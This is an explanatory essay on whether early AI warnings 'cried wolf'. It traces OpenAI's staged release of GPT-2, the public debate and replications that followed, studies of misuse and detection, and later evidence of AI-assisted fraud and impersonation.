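# Crying-wolf accusations over early AI warnings: GPT-2, the GPT-4 pause letter and Llama

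## What it means to say that AI warnings cried wolf

A crying-wolf accusation is the claim that someone has raised false alarms before and so should not be believed now. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often face it. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, made it in December 2024 while moderating a roundtable of AI experts and investors, available as the DealBook Summit podcast episode *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" and that people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

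People who make the charge repeatedly cite three episodes. In February 2019 the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but held back the full version over fears that people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", in the words of a statement in The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2023 and 2024 critics of Meta, the owner of Facebook, warned against letting anyone download its Llama models. These warnings were part of a wider dispute over biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, which *On the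 Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes.

Roose's remark makes two claims. The first is that advocates' predictions failed, though an open call for examples around the turn of 2025 brought in almost none. The second is that listeners have begun to tune out, which is a false-alarm effect, meaning a fall in trust or response to new warnings caused by earlier ones that came to nothing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can lose patience with someone who never made a failed prediction or keep following a forecaster with a dreadful record.

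At the same roundtable, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo made a much broader version of the accusation, saying that people had once feared trains and electricity as the end of the world too. Her claim is about how societies react to new machines and has little to do with the track record of anyone who warns about AI.

### The fable and the idiom

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy repeatedly tricks the villagers into running to save his flock from a wolf he knows isn't there. When a wolf does come, nobody answers his call, and the wolf eats the sheep. The Greek version ends with the moral that no one believes liars even when they tell the truth.

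English speakers have since dropped the lying from the phrase's meaning. Dictionary.com's entry for *cry wolf* dates its use for "any false alarm" to the mid-1800s, and its retelling of the story makes the boy "lonely and fearful" rather than mischievous. Merriam-Webster defines the phrase as "to give alarm unnecessarily", but doesn't specify whether that depends on what was known at the time or on how things turned out. A doctor who orders a biopsy on a suspicious lump that proves benign has raised a needless alarm only by the second standard. Critics of AI warnings tend to use that standard, and then assign the blame that the boy in the fable deserved for lying.

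Crying-wolf accusations also hold people responsible for alarms that others raised. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, warned that advanced AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, replied that the public had heard so many such promises that "even sincere warnings sound false". Her examples are rising seas, the pandemic and cryptocurrency, and Coxon had no known part in any of these. In the fable the villagers stop believing one boy, whereas the public Hendershott describes has stopped believing anyone who raises an alarm, including people who never raised one before. This may well be an accurate description of a tired public, but it is not evidence that the people warning about AI are wrong, and Hendershott allows that they could be right. The fable also gives little support to an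 argument that there is no danger, since the wolf does arrive and the villagers lose their flock because they don't believe the boy.

### Four things under one name

People use "cried wolf" to describe lies, sincere false alarms, precautionary proposals, and warnings whose timeframe has not yet passed. Evidence that would justify the accusation in one of these cases is often irrelevant in the others.

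Some of the harshest recent versions of the charge accuse the speakers of lying, by giving warnings they do not believe, and some come from people who oppose the AI industry. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign against AI, Jones (2026) accuses technology executives and researchers of "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful their products are. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise suggests that talk of extinction can double as marketing. Jones still regards AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure as serious risks, and complains that inflated talk makes them harder to take seriously. Oddly, his list of past failures includes Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars, both of which were too optimistic.

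The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the charge of insincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make a remarkably stupid corporate plot. The early statements are the best evidence, because nobody can have adopted a view to sell a product that did not exist yet. But all this evidence concerns whether the warners are sincere, and sincere people can be mistaken. Ball takes a similar position in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of its own dangerous genius so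 successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it.

A false alarm is a sincere warning of a harm that did not occur in the period the warning covered. The outcome shows whether the alarm was false, but not always whether the warner made an error. If someone puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten, they expect that it probably won't happen, so a single quiet outcome is little evidence about the quality of the estimate. Sometimes the harm doesn't occur because people acted on the warning. Programmers spent more than a decade repairing software that stored years as two digits, and when 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded that the concern had been unnecessary.

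A precautionary proposal calls for action in case a harm occurs, without predicting that it will. A villager who wants to post a lookout on the hill has not reported a wolf. Opponents can object, perhaps rightly, that the lookout costs too much or that the hill is the wrong place for him, but they cannot refute the proposal by observing that no wolf came that week. Advocates sometimes overestimate how much this distinction protects them from criticism. Asking for an expensive measure implies that the danger is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify the expense, and that implied estimate can be a poor one. If the advocate states no probability, listeners will supply their own, probably a high one.

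The horizon of some other warnings, meaning the period within which the harm could come, is still open. Coxon's ran to the end of the decade. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%, which takes the horizon to about 2036. In December 2026 nobody can say that either warning has failed. Sceptics can reasonably complain, however, that a warning with no horizon can never fail, because its author can keep postponing the disaster. Such a warning deserves little weight in either direction, and its author cannot claim to have been right.

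A single open letter may describe a danger its signatories sincerely fear, give no date for it, and ask for a measure that would make sense even if the danger were remote. Whether the letter cried wolf then depends on which of these parts the critic has in mind.

### Models, weights and release

GPT-2, GPT-4 and the Llama models are language models, programs that take in text and continue it piece by piece. To make one, engineers build a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing units, and run enormous quantities of text through it. Whenever the network's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, so engineers do not write the rules for continuing text themselves. These strengths are usually called weights, the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. "Parameter" is the general term for a number set in training this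 way. Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. The number of parameters is a common measure of a model's size, so the "70B" in Llama 2-70B stands for 70 billion parameters.

Once training ends, the weights are a set of computer files. Producing them is slow, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose.

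This is why the manner of release matters so much in these disputes. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines and takes requests over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse some requests and cut off customers. If it releases open weights, which anyone can download, it can no longer see what people do with the model or recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can also fine-tune away the safeguards. Open weights have benefits too, which they set out at length. Outside researchers can examine the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to a third party, and a few companies no longer decide alone what a model may say. Permanence also affects how to judge a warning, because a model that has done no visible harm after a year will still be available in the fifth year, when people may have found new uses for it.

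Staged release is a compromise in which the developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and leaves time after each to look for misuse. It can only give warning of harms that a smaller version can cause and that somebody is in a position to notice. If the last stage puts the full weights online, that step is as permanent as any other open release.

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. If a model gives a correct recipe for a dangerous chemical, but a web search turns up the same recipe in a minute, the model has added little risk. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing marginal risk and applied it to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and bioweapons. They found that for most of the seven, past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. This finding supports neither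 side of the dispute, because a study that doesn't measure the added risk can't show whether there is any.

Analysts still use the idea in much the same form. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes it from Kapoor and colleagues and defines it as the degree to which a model raises risks beyond "what is already within reach". What is within reach includes every earlier model, so a tenth open model may add almost no risk beyond the ninth even if the ten together have added a good deal. A critic who calls each release harmless and an advocate who calls the trend dangerous can therefore both be correct.

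### Five questions for each warning

To judge whether a particular warning deserves the accusation, a reader has to know five things about it.

1. What harm did the warner name? A flood of fake news articles and the extinction of humanity call for different evidence, and critics often test a warning about the former by the absence of the latter.
2. How likely did the warner say it was? "Will", "could" and "one chance in ten" are different statements, and only "will" fails outright when nothing happens.
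3. By when? Without a horizon there is no date on which anyone can call the warning false.
4. What action did the warner ask for? A request to delay publication by some months needs much less justification than a request to halt an industry.
5. What happened? This covers whether the harm occurred, whether the model made a difference to it, and whether anyone took the action that the warner had asked for.

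The shepherd boy was certain that a wolf was there at that moment and wanted the villagers to come running, but they found no wolf. His warning is easy to judge because we know the danger, how likely he thought it was, when he expected it, what he wanted people to do and whether he was right. We seldom know all five for warnings about AI. Hubinger, as Ball reports it, warned of human extinction and gave a probability and a horizon of about ten years. Ball mentions no specific request, and we won't know for some time whether the warning was right.

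## OpenAI withholds GPT-2 in 2019

The oldest of the three warnings is a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019. In it OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced its text generator GPT-2 and explained why it was withholding the full version. The explanation was milder than people who retell the story tend to remember. They recall OpenAI calling GPT-2 too dangerous for the public, and much of the quarrel that followed is about the difference between that claim and what OpenAI wrote.

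GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected by following links that Reddit users had posted and upvoted. The model was a scaled-up version of an earlier one, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the data. Although GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, it could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate, though far less well than specialised systems.

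GPT-2 could also write news stories. Given two sentences by OpenAI about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story and invented a biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. In the story, the unicorns are named after their "distinctive horn" but have four horns. OpenAI acknowledged such weaknesses, reporting that the model repeated itself, changed subject without reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. On subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

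### The wording of the announcement

OpenAI listed benign uses first, including writing assistants and better speech recognition, and then four malicious ones. People could use systems like GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). None of these malicious uses involves physical destruction or a machine acting on its own, so civilisation's survival since 2019 is not evidence for or against OpenAI's warning.

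OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of the four. It made two more definite claims that later readers can check. It said that new technologies were already making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, and that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online.

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It said it feared deceptive and abusive language from large language models in general. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the matter publicly again in six months. It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually need agreed rules on what to publish, a question biologists and computer-security researchers had long debated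 in their own fields.

OpenAI also acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce GPT-2 and put it online. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give people time to discuss the issue. It recommended that governments monitor the spread and abilities of such systems, but did not ask any other laboratory to hold back a model. The announcement was mostly a precautionary proposal, and a modest one, since OpenAI mainly proposed delaying its own publication.

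### Motives inside OpenAI

The best account of how OpenAI reached the decision is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers between 2019 and 2021. The idea of withholding research was older than GPT-2. In 2018, a group of academics and OpenAI employees published a report on the malicious use of AI, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or abandon publication for security reasons but left the question open.

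A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled colleagues trying out GPT-2 during 2018 and wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used GPT-2 to generate fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus and shared the results with colleagues, who became more alarmed.

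OpenAI had other reasons besides fear of misuse. Cameron described the decision as "also a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the habit of publishing everything. He expected fast progress and thought researchers had to start changing their habits while doing so would still "seem like a big joke", or they would not be ready when it mattered. He and his colleagues were also thinking about a competitor, Google, whose researchers had described a related model in January 2019 and mentioned generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application. They assumed Google would release such a model in the usual way, and wanted to frame the subject first.

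These recollections come from people with a reputation to protect, though they include some unflattering admissions. They confirm part of what critics suspected at the time, that OpenAI wanted attention and wanted to set the terms of the discussion. They also describe staff worrying about the model months before any journalist had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI invented the worry for the press.

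### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's announcement does not contain the word "dangerous", but within a day headlines were calling the model "too dangerous to release". On 15 February, the British newspaper The Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), and Nieman Lab published *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019), with the phrase in quotation marks. Other headlines attributed the judgement directly to the company, including The Hustle's *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release* and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, whose full headline adds that the generator is too dangerous to release.

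The articles were often more careful than their headlines. Cockburn quoted the sentence about deceptive and abusive language and the 50% figure for reasonable samples, but changed "misleading news articles" to "unstoppable quantities of fabricated news". Gizmodo reported the listed misuses accurately, but said the researchers had decided to "pump the brakes on the research", when OpenAI had held back only the publication.

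A headline writer could have called GPT-2 "too dangerous" in good faith, since OpenAI feared misuse and was not releasing the model. But the phrase made the danger sound established, when OpenAI had said only that it could not rule it out. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's representatives later tried to correct the impression. They said that they hadn't known GPT-2 to be dangerous but hadn't been certain that it wasn't, and that their concern was with text generators as a class.

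OpenAI contributed to the confusion. It emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time, so many reports came out at once. The Next Web complained that half the email was about a new system and half was about the ethics of releasing AI systems in general, which naturally led reporters to conflate the two. Some journalists also got to try the full model. The Guardian gave it the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and printed a fake news article that the model had written in 15 seconds. Matt Gardner, a researcher on language processing, protested on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had been given the same chance, and concluded that OpenAI had deliberately inflated the story. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a similar complaint and cited the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse" as an example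 of the resulting coverage. Without access to the full model, independent experts could not tell the public how good it was.

### Hype or precaution

Opinion divided largely by profession. At the end of 2019, CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, found that many machine-learning researchers had criticised OpenAI for courting publicity and damaging academic openness. It found that people who worked on AI policy had mostly welcomed the attempt to start a discussion, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation before OpenAI was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

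The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, summed up the accusation of hype in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Academics were objecting that GPT-2 was nothing special, and that OpenAI could therefore only be keeping it secret to make it look special. Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic advance but thought the objection missed the point. He wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was astonished by it, and that a tool that might multiply the scale of disinformation deserved discussion even if its design was not original.

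Each side could find support in OpenAI's results. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.5, against a previous record of 18.3. Shevlane quotes one researcher who joked that an improvement of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous. On LAMBADA, a test in which the right word depends on a long stretch of earlier text, GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, while humans score between 1 and 2. The LAMBADA result matters more for the misuses OpenAI had in mind, because a fake article has to stay coherent for longer than a sentence.

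Shevlane has a good explanation of why so many researchers took OpenAI's warning as a boast. A laboratory that calls its model risky has to argue that the model can do something new, and academics also earn credit for doing something new. University researchers already resented industrial laboratories for taking more than their share, so almost any warning from OpenAI about its own work would have sounded to them like a claim to a breakthrough.

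Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joined the mockery, pointing out that every new human could potentially generate fake news too and asking whether people should stop making babies. His joke relies on an argument about marginal risk, that if people already write all the disinformation anyone wants, a machine that writes more of it changes little. Yochai Benkler, a scholar at Harvard, made the argument seriously that summer in remarks that appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019). He argued that the most damaging fake stories come from political extremists and trolls who know which subjects stir up hatred, and that the ability to generate false text in bulk would not affect most disinformation.

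Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made the fullest case for publishing the weights in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, lose most of their power once people know they exist. He wrote that Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas thirty years of Photoshop had done little harm. Zhang also thought that none of the samples OpenAI had shown was good enough for direct misuse, and that OpenAI had picked the best ones. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set of unselected outputs, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the samples OpenAI had showcased.

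Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried mainly about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When someone flooded an American regulator with invented comments against net neutrality, the fakes were detectable because their wording was nearly identical. Varying the wording by hand would have taken time and money, and a model like GPT-2 would remove that obstacle. Zelikman doubted that knowing text could be faked would protect people as it had with photographs, since people communicate mostly through writing and speech. Readers who could no longer trust written comments would have to give up anonymity online or retreat into small circles of people they already knew.

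Zelikman seems to have the stronger argument on this point. Knowing that some comments are fake does not help a reader identify which ones, and OpenAI had already made the technology famous without releasing the model. But his argument concerns what such models would eventually do, and he conceded that withholding GPT-2 could not last, as he expected a copy to be online within a few months.

The previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. Howard estimated that a model with ten times the parameters would need about eighty processors for the same month, which would cost roughly $50,000 to rent, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. He concluded that the public would have at least a couple of months to prepare. He thought this valuable because in computer security, people who find a flaw are expected to give warning before they publish it. But he also concluded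 that a foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

The EFF rejected the comparison with computer security that OpenAI had invited by calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Security researchers who practise responsible disclosure keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, then publish. In GPT-2's case, no maker could issue a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. The EFF also faulted OpenAI for publishing a list of bullet points instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and feared that other companies would take the episode as permission to publish less. It wanted OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

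Several critics would have accepted some form of delay. Zhang allowed that a short gap between paper and code might be wise for an especially risky deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI gave a date for releasing the code. The EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and objected mainly to how it did so. Zelikman, who defended OpenAI's decision, would have preferred a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers would use the time.

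He valued OpenAI's decision most as a rehearsal. GPT-2 was a "good toy example", he wrote, with real but limited consequences, and it was better to argue about publication now than to wait for a system that could do serious damage. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said much the same in August in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that withholding the model had not been particularly useful because it was so easy to replicate, but that doing so might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

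The precedent argument could justify a warning about almost anything, which is its weakness. If the purpose is practice, the model need not be dangerous, and the public should be told that the warning is only practice. OpenAI came close to saying this in its announcement, but hardly anyone who saw only the headlines would have known.

### Two replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to announce a full-sized copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he reports spending about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019, and €600 to €800 of his own money. The project also needed an expensive week on specialised processors at least as powerful as OpenAI's. A Google programme for researchers provided this for free, and its staff usually granted his requests. He had never used these processors or this type of model before. He planned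 to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Talks with OpenAI and other researchers changed Leahy's mind. OpenAI also helped him measure his model properly, which showed that it was much weaker than the original. It scored 109 on LAMBADA, where lower is better, and GPT-2 scored 8.6. In his *Addendum*, Leahy guessed that his model's writing was less capable, and so less dangerous, than that of even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still kept the model private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one, and partly because releasing it would have undermined the argument for caution that he now wanted to make.

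Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, and gathered their own pages from Reddit links. Google again supplied the computing, which was worth about $50,000, close to Howard's first estimate. Their model matched GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran, and they put the weights online in August 2019. They reasoned that if two students with no background in language modelling could replicate GPT-2, many others could too, and that such models were the best tools for detecting the text they produce. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's secrecy did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication.

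The critics were therefore right that GPT-2 was easy to rebuild, but less right that withholding it would achieve nothing. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face had chosen to hold back their larger models. The delay lasted about six months. It depended on the goodwill of people who could have ended it, and it gave no protection against anyone who had $50,000 and was willing to ignore OpenAI's views.

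### Release in four stages

In February, OpenAI published one small model and promised to reconsider. It first described its plan as a staged release in May, when it released the next size up and began sharing the two largest models with selected partners, eventually including research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The sharing partly met the EFF's request for academic access, although OpenAI still gave no date for releasing the full model.

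| Release of the weights | Parameters as first reported | Parameters as later reported |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 117 million | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 345 million | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 762 million | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million |

OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters in its four GPT-2 models, as it explained on the page where it hosts the code, and later corrected the figures. Accounts of GPT-2 use both sets of figures, which can make the four models look like seven or eight.

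The February model came with a licence that asked users to "use GPT-2 responsibly" and to label its output. Shevlane found no sign that OpenAI ever tried to enforce it. In May the company judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest, and noted that many others could already train a model as good. In August it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider.

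OpenAI released the full weights on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report OpenAI published with the weights, cites minimal evidence of misuse up to then and the benefits seen from the smaller versions. It also concedes, as critics had argued since February, that motivated people could rebuild the largest model whatever OpenAI decided, because the method had been described and the smaller models were public.

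## What happened after GPT-2 was released

While OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, it and its partners tested how convincing the model's writing was, whether extremists could use the model and whether software could recognise its writing. OpenAI also watched for real misuse and found very little. This finding matters most to the charge of crying wolf, but OpenAI was less able to check it than the others.

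### Readers' trust in GPT-2's news

The report by Solaiman and colleagues includes two experiments on fake news by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article, and the experimenters kept only its most readable attempts. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the score for genuine articles.

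The second experiment left out the human editor, because a propagandist who wants thousands of articles has no time to pick out the good ones. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions of GPT-2, all from the same opening sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per version through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to a score from 1 to 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model.

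Anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version by then, so OpenAI had to judge how much harm the full model would add. The rise of 0.19 between the two was not statistically significant, and was equivalent to about one reader in five giving one extra point on one of the three questions. OpenAI wrote that such a small increase made it more inclined to release the model. Kreps and McCain were a little more guarded. They expected the difference to become significant with more readers, and noted that 19 people had given the full model's stories top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million version. The larger rise, of 0.65, was between the 355-million version and the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August.

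Some readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible overall. One complained that a story made no sense because it had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written what they read. The experiments did not test whether readers would share such a story or change their minds because of it.

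### Extremist text and the detector

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. They counted characteristic words in the output and sorted it by topic to see whether it matched each model's ideology. It mostly did, and the models picked up the vocabulary quickly, although the far-right model at one point produced an attack on imperialism and Christianity. The work showed that an extremist group could mass-produce propaganda this way, but not that any group had done so or that the results would persuade anyone.

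Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The Middlebury team tried the detector that came with Grover, a similar model, and in a small test its accuracy fell steeply on the fine-tuned output. But the detector rarely mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even one or two in a hundred of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason to be suspicious.

OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. OpenAI thought this was too low for the detector to be used alone, and some arithmetic shows why. OpenAI tested it on equal amounts of human and machine text, but people wrote most of the text online in 2019. If a machine wrote one in a hundred posts on a website, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900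 genuine ones. About five in six flagged posts would be genuine.

Short texts were even harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues report that detection accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. They also found larger models' writing harder to detect and expected this trend to continue. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and information about where a post came from, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

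### "No strong evidence of misuse so far"

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and by talking to security experts and officials. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had caused their interest, which had declined by mid-May.

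OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its method of looking for misuse was reasonably good at finding amateurs who discussed their plans in public, but poor at finding governments and skilled criminals, who do not. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The finding also covers only the months before OpenAI released the full weights, so it could not show what people would do with them.

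Max Weiss, then a 21-year-old student at Harvard, showed how much such monitoring could miss. The American government invites the public to comment online on proposed rules, and Weiss realised how easily a program could flood the process. Harvard Gazette (2020) reports that he wanted federal agencies to understand the danger. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, reports that his program submitted 1,001 invented comments on a proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in Idaho. These made up more than half of all the comments the site received, and Weiss then withdrew them. The technology site Input identifies the model as GPT-2.

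According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the website blocked one of the internet addresses Weiss was using, but comments from the others kept arriving. He then showed a selection of 26 comments to 108 people who had passed a test in spotting machine text. They correctly identified comments as human or machine-written 49% of the time, about as well as guessing.

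The abstract in beSpacific's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* dates the submissions to 26–30 October 2019, about a week before OpenAI published its finding. Weiss meant no harm, so his experiment does not contradict OpenAI, but someone with worse intentions could have done the same without visiting a forum. This was the misuse Eric Zelikman had feared, since Weiss's comments had none of the repeated wording that exposed 21 million fake comments on net neutrality.

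The absence of evidence is still some evidence that crude abuse of GPT-2 was not widespread. If thousands of people had been using the model that way, some would probably have bragged or shared their tools where OpenAI was looking.

### The four misuses in 2025 and 2026

In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI warned that language models could be used for misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. People now use AI for all four, but the evidence is uneven, and much of it concerns fake voices and pictures, which GPT-2 could not make.

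The best figures are for fraud. The FBI's report on online crime in 2025 was the first to count cases involving AI separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.877 billion, so AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, which took $8.6 billion overall, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

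These scams often require the criminal to keep a victim talking for a long time. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the FBI's warning covered chat generators as well as deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Using chat generators in these scams is close to what OpenAI feared from a text generator, though the deception takes longer than ordinary spam.

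The FBI said that its AI figures might be too low. Victims can report AI use only if they notice it, and a well-written phishing email gives no clue to what wrote it. But the figures also include scams that might have worked without AI. They show that criminals use AI on a large scale, but they do not measure how much AI adds to the risk.

Impersonation has become more elaborate than OpenAI described. Solaiman and colleagues gave the example of impersonating someone in email. In January 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to trick the engineering company Arup into transferring $25 million, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled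 scams for the first time* (2026) lists cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos of relatives among the methods the FBI has seen.

Older frauds remain common too. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, puts 2025 losses to criminals posing as government officials at $797.9 million, including frauds that used no AI. OpenAI was right that AI would help people impersonate others, although the best-known cases use technology quite unlike GPT-2.

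Abusive AI-generated content has also done serious harm, but this harm comes from image and video generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites surveys in which 15% of British adults said they had seen deepfake pornographic images, and 2.2% of respondents across ten countries said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Some victims are too embarrassed to report such abuse. As for faked posts, the FBI's list of methods includes fake social media profiles, and Weiss had shown in 2019 that machine-written comments could pass as the opinions of ordinary citizens.

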